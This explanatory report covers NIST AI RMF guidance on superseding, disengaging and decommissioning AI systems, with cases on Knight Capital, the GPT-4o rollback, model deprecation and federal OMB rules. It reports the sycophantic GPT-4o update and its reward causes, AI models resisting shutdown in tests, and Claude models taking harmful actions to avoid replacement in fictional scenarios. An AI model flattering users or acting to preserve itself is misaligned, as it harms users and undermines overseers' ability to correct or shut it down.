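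An organization can give reviewers authority by letting them veto a launch. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes a veto body that would check whether a deployment violates licensing terms and, within 30 days, approve it, require modifications or refuse it. Fixed quotas for representation would keep privileged groups from dominating the body. The time limit prevents reviewers from stalling a project indefinitely, but an organization that copies the idea has to decide what happens if they miss the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a team can get approved by submitting more material than reviewers can read in time. License compliance is also a much narrower test than MANAGE 1.1, because a system that does nothing useful could still comply.

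A less drastic arrangement requires a reviewer's signature for every launch but lets a senior executive override a refusal in writing, with a copy to the board. Executives still make the decision, in keeping with GOVERN 2.3, but it is harder for them to ignore a warning and later claim they never received it.

Board committees are well placed to receive such reports because they oversee the executives. At Microsoft, the leaders of the responsible AI program regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Below the board, a Responsible AI Council holds quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, leads the council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Scott's position gives the council influence, but it also gives one of its leaders a direct interest in the success of Microsoft's AI products. A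 body that meets four times a year could not examine 2,500 releases, so a council or board committee is more useful for settling disputes and deciding on the few launches with the most serious risks.

Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal auditors evaluate whether a bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but they generally do not repeat the validators' work. An auditor could pick 50 recent launches and check whether each one had approval before its release date and whether the team met the conditions. This comes too late to prevent the first bad launch, but it can reveal that teams are not following the approval process.

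Internal auditors work for the organization they review, and their position is stronger when an outside supervisor also examines it. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports that risk managers warn the United States is substituting auditors for bank supervisors, which could compromise independence. A bank that relied mainly on its own auditors to check its models would again be reviewing itself.

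## Taking a system in operation out of use

An approval to launch relies on forecasts, some of which will be wrong. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organization needs mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who understand that they are responsible for doing this. MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to and recovering from previously unknown risks.

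### Supersede, disengage and deactivate

NIST explains "supersede" as bypassing but does not define "disengage" or "deactivate". Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a triage model to give each arriving patient an urgency score, and the waiting-list software orders patients by that score.

- To **supersede** the model is to have something else do its work. Nurses might score the patients, or an earlier version of the model might take over. The bypassed model may still be running.
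- To **disengage** the model is to disconnect its scores from the waiting list. The model can go on scoring in the background, so engineers can study the fault without affecting anyone.
- To **deactivate** the model is to switch it off, so that it produces no scores at all.

The hospital can do any of these without the others, sometimes with bad results. If it disengages the model without superseding it, nobody judges urgency and patients wait in order of arrival. If it deactivates the model without disengaging it, the waiting-list software may keep using old scores or treat a missing score as the lowest urgency.

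A rollback supersedes a released version with an earlier one, which works well if the earlier version is still compatible with everything around it. Deactivating a system is different from decommissioning it, although NIST writes "deactivating/decommissioning" as if the two were the same. Decommissioning is permanent and also covers data and records, so a hospital that switches its model off for a weekend has only deactivated it.

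### The Playbook's five situations

In the Playbook, NIST gives five examples of situations in which one of these actions may be necessary.

| Situation | Example with the triage model |
|---|---|
| The system reaches the end of its lifetime | The vendor stops supporting the model |
| Risk exceeds the organization's tolerance | The model underrates 8% of urgent patients, and the hospital's limit is 5% |
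| Adequate mitigation is beyond the organization's capacity | Retraining would fix the fault, but the hospital has no data scientists and cannot afford to hire any |
| Feasible mitigation falls short of laws, standards or norms | The hospital could avoid errors by not scoring patients who speak no English, but they would then wait unlawfully long |
| Monitoring detects an impending risk, and nobody can find or apply a fix in time | The model underrates heatstroke, a heat wave will arrive on Saturday, and a repair would take three weeks |

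The examples about capacity and timing are useful because engineers who know how to repair a system often want to keep it running in the meantime. The decision should depend on whether their organization can make the repair before someone gets hurt.

Under MANAGE 2.3, NIST suggests that organizations "decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances". Taken literally, this would mean permanently retiring even a triage model that engineers could repair in a week. The advice under MANAGE 2.4 is more sensible because it allows for temporary removal and redeployment.

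NIST also notes that performance inconsistent with intended use does not always increase risk. For example, managers may find that the triage scores also predict demand for beds, which is an unintended use but not a reason to stop using the system. A more serious problem is a system that causes harm while working as intended, like the benefits agency's fraud model at its lower threshold. The wording of MANAGE 2.4 arguably does not cover this case, but the Playbook's example about exceeding risk tolerance does.

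### The steps of a shutdown

The Playbook mentions most parts of a shutdown procedure but doesn't put them in order. A workable sequence for the triage model starts long before anything goes wrong.

The hospital begins by setting thresholds for action, which NIST treats as part of continual monitoring. Suppose 140 urgent patients arrive each week and the model normally underrates 2% of them, or about three. If the hospital disengages the model whenever it underrates seven or more in a week, chance alone would trigger a stop about once a year. If the true error rate rose to 8%, the model would reach the threshold in more than nine weeks out of ten. A lower threshold would detect smaller increases in the error rate but cause more false alarms.

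MANAGE 2.3, which covers responding to previously unknown risks, is harder to prepare for because no one can set a threshold for a cause they haven't thought of. The hospital can still count bad outcomes, such as patients who collapse in the waiting room, and investigate any increase.

Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the system. A hospital, for example, might give it to the nurse in charge of each shift, because a committee may not be able to respond between meetings. It makes sense to require several approvals to launch a system but only one person's decision to stop it, provided that an unnecessary stop does little harm.

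The fallback here is manual triage. If a nurse takes four minutes to score a patient and 200 patients arrive each day, the hospital needs about 13 extra hours of nursing time daily. Nurses who have relied on the model for a year may also be out of practice. NIST suggests regularly reviewing plans for backup systems, and a drill would show whether the nurses can keep up.

Staff also need to know which systems are connected to the model. The monitors that send it patients' readings may stall if nothing receives the data. Bed-planning software that uses the model's scores may treat missing scores as a sign that there are no urgent patients, and release beds that the hospital is about to need.

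When the nurse in charge orders a stop, staff switch to manual triage, disconnect the scores from the waiting list, and check that the scores no longer affect it. This check is needed because a status light may read "off" while a second copy of the model is running on another server. The nurses must also reassess everyone already waiting, because disconnecting the model does not correct the scores it has already given.

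Before technicians restart or reinstall anything, they should copy the evidence, including the model version, the patient data it received, its scores and the system logs. NIST suggests preserving such material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. It also suggests analyzing the root cause internally and reviewing the process. The review should establish why nobody noticed the fault sooner.

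Finally, the hospital decides whether the model can return. NIST recommends setting criteria for redeployment, and decommissioning components that cannot be updated to meet them, but it leaves the content of the criteria to the organization. The hospital could require that:

- engineers can reproduce the fault and explain it;
- the repaired model handles both the cases it got wrong and a fresh set of cases;
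- the model stays within its error limit for several weeks while disengaged;
- someone who neither built nor repaired it approves the restart.

These criteria are best written before an incident, because once the nurses are working 13 extra hours a day, the hospital will be under strong pressure to accept a repair that merely looks plausible.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

According to NIST, removing a system safely requires protocols that minimize disruption and harm downstream. Some systems therefore cannot simply be switched off.

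If a self-driving car's software shuts down at 110 kilometers per hour and the person inside needs ten seconds to look up and take the wheel, the car travels about 300 meters with nobody steering. The car needs enough working equipment to slow down and pull over, or to keep driving until the person has clearly taken control. Meanwhile, the operator can stop the rest of the fleet from starting new trips, which carries much less risk.

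The hospital faces a slower version of this problem if the triage model crosses its threshold at midnight with only one nurse on duty. Suppose 50 patients will arrive before morning, five of them urgent. With an error rate of 8%, the model would underrate an urgent patient on at most about two such nights in five. If the hospital saw patients in order of arrival instead, most of the urgent ones could wait behind people with sprained ankles.

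Leaving the model connected until more staff arrive may therefore be the safer choice. The hospital can call in a second nurse, ask ambulances to go elsewhere, and have the nurse on duty briefly check the patients the model ranks lowest. These measures reduce the risk while allowing the department to continue triage.

An organization could use the same reasoning to keep a system running indefinitely. The decision to continue should therefore expire at a set time, such as the 7 a.m. shift change, and a senior doctor should have to approve any extension. A hospital that can never find enough staff to replace the model launched it without an adequate fallback.

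### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because it failed to stop a malfunctioning program in time. The program, SMARS, was a conventional order router, not a machine-learning model, but it acted far faster than its operators could follow. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

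SMARS took customers' orders and sent them to the market, often in smaller pieces. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code that reused the signal for activating Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

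At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. It eventually lost around $10 million for each minute of trading.

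Technology staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This rollback made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the reused signal, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened or how much of the loss it caused.

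Knight's staff restored old code under conditions it was not written for, and tried to repair the router, SMARS, before disconnecting it from the market. Disconnecting it first would have prevented further unwanted trades whatever the cause, although some customers' orders would have gone unfilled and Knight would still have had to unwind the positions it had built up.

No preset limit forced that decision. Senior staff noticed a large position building in an internal account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could halt trading. The monitoring tool did not display limits or send automatic alerts, and its reports were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. The SEC concluded that technology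 staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Better analysis of an earlier incident might have helped. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster-recovery test to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not consider more broadly whether the firm could prevent erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

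### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had more time when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

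The company took about four days to go from full release to rollback:

- **April 24–25, Thursday and Friday:** OpenAI released the update in stages, then monitored users' feedback and internal signals over the weekend.
- **April 27, Sunday:** By now it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly.
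- **April 28, Monday:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.
- **April 29, Tuesday:** The rollback was complete for free users, and chief executive Sam Altman expected to finish it for paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The new prompt was a mitigation because the faulty version stayed in use; the rollback then superseded that version. OpenAI said it took a day to complete the rollback so that it could keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some people therefore had the sycophantic version for longer, but the prompt change had already reduced the harm. Knight had no such interim measure and was losing money every second. OpenAI was also returning to a complete version that had served the public days earlier, whereas Knight reactivated a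 function it had not used for nine years.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process, so it had no threshold for stopping the release. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

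In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, more tentative account, published on May 2, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

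Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, criticized the first account as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second account comes closer to the process review that NIST recommends, because it explains both what went wrong in training and how the update got through testing.

OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treating problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. These criteria are useful for future releases but include no maximum level of sycophancy, so reviewers still have to decide how much is acceptable. Neither account estimates how many people the faulty update harmed.

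### NIST's work on gaps in incident response

In *AI Incident Management*, the opening talk at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, Raunak and Cihon (2026) classed sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm as a malfunction rather than an attack. They also asked whether existing guidance was sufficient for AI incidents.

NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. According to NIST's summary, the report covers gaps in preparedness and response as well as the responsibilities of the organizations involved. The areas for future work include:

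- updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, including the publication SP 800-61;
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents;
- monitoring systems, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and who is responsible for what.

The guidance in SP 800-61, whose latest revision NIST (2025) finalized in April 2025, was written for cyberattacks and fits malfunctions poorly. After an attack, a company can often remove the intruder and restore the system as it was, but if the triage model itself is at fault, restoring it brings the fault back.

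The workshop findings are participants' own reports and don't measure how well organizations respond to incidents. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), an opinion article by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, similarly observes that not many organizations have updated their response plans for AI incidents, but it gives no figures.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, joint US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), also covers shutting down AI agents during training and checking before work resumes. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests.

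The unclear division of responsibilities is a practical problem for any organization that buys its AI. The hospital might get its triage model from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. The hospital can disconnect the scores from its waiting list, but perhaps only the vendor can restore an earlier version, and only the language model's developer can correct a fault in the language model itself. Under MANAGE 3.1, NIST suggests verifying contingency processes for critical systems from third parties. For the hospital, this includes finding out before launch whether anyone at the vendor will respond on nights and weekends.

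## Retiring a system for good and dealing with what remains

An organization that retires a system permanently has to decide what to do about the model, its data and the people who relied on it. In GOVERN 1.7, NIST calls for procedures to decommission AI systems in a way that does not "increase risks or decrease the organization's trustworthiness".

Carelessly deleting a retired AI system can destroy records that are still needed. NIST warns in its AI RMF Playbook that a retired system may still fall under regulatory requirements or matter to a later security or legal investigation. Suppose a benefits agency replaces its fraud model and wipes the old one. If a claimant sues over a wrongful flag two years later, the agency cannot show how the old model scored the claim, and the claimant may reasonably suspect a cover-up.

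### The steps of decommissioning

NIST lists topics for a decommissioning policy but does not arrange them as a procedure. The benefits agency could proceed in this order:

1. List everything that depends on the model. An inventory of AI systems, which NIST recommends under GOVERN 1.6, is the starting point. Server logs may reveal other programs that request scores without anyone having recorded it.
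2. Give notice to caseworkers, the owners of connected systems and groups that represent claimants, and ask them what could go wrong. Under MANAGE 2.2, NIST suggests collecting such feedback because decommissioning can cause harm that the organization would not otherwise see.
3. Migrate to the replacement, ideally after running both systems on the same claims for a while. The replacement needs its own determination to proceed.
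4. Preserve the same evidence as after an incident, along with any explanations the model gave. Decide where to store them, for how long, and who may open them.
5. Delete duplicates and any data that the agency has no legal or practical reason to keep.
6. Revoke access by closing accounts, keys and network connections, then check that no copy of the model still responds.

*Decommission*, the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for government bodies, treats retirement as covering the whole production system and warns of unauthorized access and data breaches. NIST's advice creates one such danger by including usernames and passwords among the items to preserve, since an archived system may not run without them. The agency retiring the system should therefore change every password that still opens a live database before it seals the archive.

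The trained model is the hardest item to decide on. Keeping it lets the agency reproduce a disputed score, but someone could steal it or quietly put it back into use. A reasonable compromise is to keep a sealed copy and delete it when claimants can no longer sue.

### Harm that outlasted the 2020 exam algorithm

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which NIST lists among its references for GOVERN 1.7, examines an algorithm whose effects continued after its withdrawal. In March 2020 the pandemic led UK-based exam boards to cancel that summer's A levels. Students in more than 160 countries take these school-leaving exams, and universities use the results to select applicants. In place of the exams, the boards had teachers estimate each student's grade in each subject and rank the students in that subject without ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using the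 ranking and the school's past results.

The boards released the adjusted grades in August, and students protested around the world. Within a week, the Cambridge exam board withdrew the grades and promised that no student would receive a grade below their teacher's estimate.

The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, most of them twice, and held 103 informal conversations to find out what remained. All 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same after the revision. But the teachers had chosen their estimates while ranking students for the algorithm, and the boards never asked them to grade again from scratch. One teacher said that "the ghost of the algorithm is still there", and all of them said they would have graded differently without the forced ranking.

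Some teachers had also expected the algorithm to raise their estimates, because they usually marked practice exams harshly to make students work harder. Any estimates they set low for this reason presumably stayed low. The teachers received no pay for the extra work, and angry students blamed them for the results. One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours.

The finding about the ranking is persuasive because the boards removed the last step of the process and kept the inputs that teachers had prepared for it. The study cannot show how many grades the ranking changed, because nobody produced a second set of grades without it. The interviews began almost a year after the events, and in the second round the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint before asking participants to reflect, which may have encouraged them to find one. Cancelling the exams would also have caused distress whatever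 system of substitute grades was used.

Even so, these students got a better remedy than most people do. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned algorithms, found that when owners withdrew an algorithm after deployment, in most cases they did not reconsider its past decisions. It treats the exam boards as an exception.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes several ways a withdrawn system can keep influencing an organization. Staff may go on using its categories, lose the skill to judge cases themselves, or leave its scores in official records. Frimpong's clearest example is an algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used until 2019 to flag childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and in 2021 fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. The evidence for the subtler effects is weaker.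 Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows whether Amazon's abandoned hiring tool influenced its recruiters afterward.

A decommissioning plan should therefore cover the system's past decisions as well as its software. If the benefits agency had used its model at the lower threshold, it would have 5,750 flagged claims to reconsider, which would take 2,875 hours at half an hour each. Caseworkers should review the original evidence without seeing the old scores. The agency should also mark those scores as withdrawn in its live records, or it might train the replacement on them and reproduce the same errors.

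### Users who depend on a retired model

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update it had rolled back in April. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more of the warmth and customization users had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that number would be half a million people.

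OpenAI gave ordinary subscribers 15 days' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o. Business and education customers could keep using the model in their customized chatbots for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described emotional attachment to it. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), which suggests that how OpenAI removed the model mattered as well as the loss itself.

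*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify a much larger set of posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. Both studies sampled posts from a protest hashtag, so they help explain why some users objected but cannot show how common such dependence was.

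Strong attachment is also an argument for retirement. Wu notes that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. If a model encourages unhealthy reliance, keeping it available lets that reliance deepen, but ending access abruptly is hardest on the people who rely on it most. A developer can first close the model to new users, then give existing users more time and some help to switch. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

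Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them.

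The company's reasons include the loss to users and researchers who value an old model. It also reports that in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. Its most speculative reason is that retirement might affect the models' welfare.

Keeping the weights allows a company to bring a model back, but it does not help users who have lost access. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised this for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Stored weights also need protection from theft for as long as the company keeps them.

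### Customers who lose a vendor's model

A business can plan when to retire its own AI systems, but it does not control when a vendor retires one it uses. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes to handle failures or incidents in high-risk third-party AI. A planned retirement is arguably neither, so a customer that reads this narrowly could prepare for an outage but not for a scheduled retirement. The MANAGE 3 category partly fills this gap by calling for continued monitoring of third-party resources and pre-trained models.

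Suppose a vendor built the hospital's triage system on a language model whose developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring it. The vendor needs 30 days to adapt the system to a new model, and the hospital then needs 45 days to validate the result. That takes 75 days in total, so the hospital would have no triage model for 15 days. Manual triage requires about 13 extra nursing hours a day, so the gap would add about 200 hours of work. The gap would be longer if the vendor was slow to pass on the notice. Anthropic, for example, emails its direct customers, and some cloud platforms that offer its models set their own retirement dates.

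The hospital can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the vendor to forward any notice within days and to name a tested replacement in advance. It can also look up the earliest possible retirement date, which Anthropic publishes for its active models.

The vendor should build on a fixed version of the model where one exists. Wu reports that OpenAI offered developers chatgpt-4o-latest, a version of GPT-4o that changed over time, and removed it on February 17, 2026. The most recent fixed version dated from November 2024, so a developer who had tuned a product to the model's later behavior had no exact substitute.

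### Open-weight models

A hospital that runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download, can keep its copy for as long as it likes, although it may have to find and repair faults without the developer's help.

A developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model after people have downloaded its weights. If 10,000 people have downloaded them and 99% delete them on request, 100 people still have copies. Changing the license may deter a law-abiding company but not someone who wants to misuse the model. Anyone who still has the weights can also try to train away the model's safeguards.

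The developer can still publish a warning and a safer version, and websites that host the weights can remove them. These measures reach careful users and slow the spread, but they do little to stop someone determined to misuse the model. The decision to publish is therefore the last effective chance to prevent that kind of misuse. A cautious developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, and publish the weights only after a period of real use. That trial will not reveal every danger, because users cannot modify the model freely until they have the weights.

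### Orders to delete models

Regulators sometimes force a company to destroy a model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because it takes away what the company gained by breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first used it against the data firm Cambridge Analytica in 2019. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC ordered the deletion of algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from data illegally collected from Facebook users.

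In January 2021 the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete models, including facial recognition technology, that it had developed with unlawfully obtained user data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement welcoming this as a "course correction", since the FTC had previously let violators keep such technology. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) recounts that by 2023 the FTC had imposed similar terms on the children's diet app Kurbo, the education company Edmodo and Amazon's camera company Ring. CyberScoop reports that the Ring order covered algorithms derived from customers' videos that the company had unlawfully reviewed.

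An order to delete only the data would let a company keep most of the benefit, because a trained model works without its training data. But under the phrase "in whole or in part", a company that trained a model on a million photographs of people would have to delete the whole model even if it had obtained only a thousand of them unlawfully. It could then train a similar model on the lawful photographs, so it would mainly lose time and the cost of computing. Deletion also doesn't reverse decisions the model has already influenced, and a regulator may struggle to confirm that the company has found every copy.

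A company ordered to delete a model cannot follow NIST's suggestion to store the retired model. It can still keep a record of what the model was, which data went into it, and who verified the deletion. If the model may be evidence in another case, the company should raise this with the regulator before destroying it.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy later spread beyond unlawfully collected data and other enforcers and private litigants began to seek it. The FTC may now be moving away from it. In 2026 the agency announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive data practices. The settlement, which needed court approval, involved no payment or deletion of data, according to Law360. On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained available but that a remedy "needs to actually solve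 the problem".

The agency has not stopped ordering deletion altogether. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed more than 10.1 million students' information. That order concerned stored data and a security failure, so it is weak evidence of whether the FTC would still make a company destroy a model. If companies come to expect settlements like OkCupid's, they have less reason to check where their training data came from.

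## Federal rules that require agencies to stop noncompliant AI

The NIST framework's cease clause is voluntary. Since 2024, however, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for the executive branch, has required US federal agencies to stop using certain AI systems that lack specified safeguards.

OMB issued the rule as a memorandum, a written instruction from its director to the heads of agencies. The current memorandum, M-25-21, binds executive departments and independent regulatory agencies, but not private companies or state governments. It creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly flagged by a federal system cannot rely on the memo alone in court. It also sets no penalty for agencies that fail to comply, though OMB can demand reports and hold reviews, and outsiders can compare an agency's published records with the rule.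 The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the required safeguards.

### M-24-10, the 2024 rule

Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, signed the earlier memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on March 28, 2024. It gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to apply minimum practices to two categories of AI, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance" (Young, 2024).

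Safety-impacting AI can affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic government assets. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* gives the example of Homeland Security software that looks for contraband in suitcases. Rights-impacting AI affects civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or access to public services. A system fell into either category only if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action.

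Even if it met the deadline, an agency had to stop using a system as soon as practicable if the system's risks exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough. It also had to stop using AI for its decisions if it could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination. In softer terms, Young said agencies "should not" use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, or AI that failed to show its expected benefits in realistic tests. For further practices, Young referred agencies to the NIST framework, among other sources.

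An agency unable to meet the deadline could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. Its chief AI officer, the official responsible for carrying out the memo, could also waive individual requirements.

### M-25-21, the 2025 rule

A year later, President Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to adopt AI faster but kept the rule that they must apply minimum practices or stop using the AI. Agencies had 365 days to comply, until April 3, 2026, which was 16 months after Young's deadline.

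A single category, high-impact AI, replaced the earlier two. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy, access to government resources and to services such as housing and credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets.

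The memo also lists 15 groups of purposes for which OMB presumes AI to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants for federal employment, and detecting fraud against government services. If the benefits agency with the fraud model were federal, OMB would presume the model to be high-impact.

High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices. The last column suggests how the benefits agency could meet each one.

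| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | Example with the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, identify benefits and plan how to mitigate risks | Run the model on recent claims with the normal share of fraud |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights, obtain an independent review, and have an official sign to accept the risk | Compare the model with the current process and sign for the expected number of wrongful flags |
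| Ongoing monitoring | Check for adverse effects and for changes in the system or its setting | Count how many flags caseworkers overturn each month |
| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Teach caseworkers that 62% of flags at the stricter threshold are wrong |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Keep paying claims if the model stops responding |
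| Remedies or appeals | Offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Have a second caseworker reconsider a disputed flag |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Add a comment form for claimants and caseworkers |

The impact assessment adds two items missing from NIST's documentation questions, a comparison of the system with existing agency processes and the signature of the person who accepted the risk. But the independent reviewer has less influence under M-25-21 than under the earlier M-24-10. Reviewers used to have to ensure that expected benefits outweighed potential risks, whereas now they identify concerns and pass them to the official who accepts the risk. M-25-21 also omits the earlier requirements to notify people of an adverse decision involving AI and, where practicable, to let them choose a human alternative.

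OMB appears not to have amended or replaced M-25-21 as of early December 2026. Homeland Security's revised AI policy, which took effect in September, aligns with that memo.

### Two duties to stop, and the exceptions

If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty applies only to the AI, so the benefits agency could disconnect its fraud model and keep the software that pays claims. The stop can be temporary. If the model lacked an appeal process, the agency could resume using it after adding one.

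The other duty is to stop using a system when "proper risk mitigation" is impossible. This would apply if the model wrongly flagged too many people at every useful threshold and human review did not help. Vought's memo does not define "proper" mitigation. Agency officials decide how much risk to accept, and the memo encourages agencies to give that responsibility to whoever is accountable for the program's results. A manager who has promised to cut fraud may therefore decide whether the fraud model is too risky. The duty to stop is mandatory, but it still has the weakness of letting an agency set its own risk tolerance.

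A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary to the extent the law and government policy allow.

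Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. Agencies should still let people opt in and out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense because an agency may need a trial to learn whether a system works, but Vought sets no maximum length or number of users.

### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

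FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the compliance status of 15 of them in April 2026.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
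| Labor | Reported one high-impact use; said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as unfinished and independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
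| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Said it had terminated nothing for noncompliance; published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

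Veterans Affairs has the strongest record here because it reported on many systems, including some that assist with colonoscopies and breast exams. Agencies fill in these inventories themselves, though, and a completed "testing" field does not show whether the test was any good. NASA's answers also differed from its own inventory, which is a reason to give detailed entries more weight than a spokesperson's summary.

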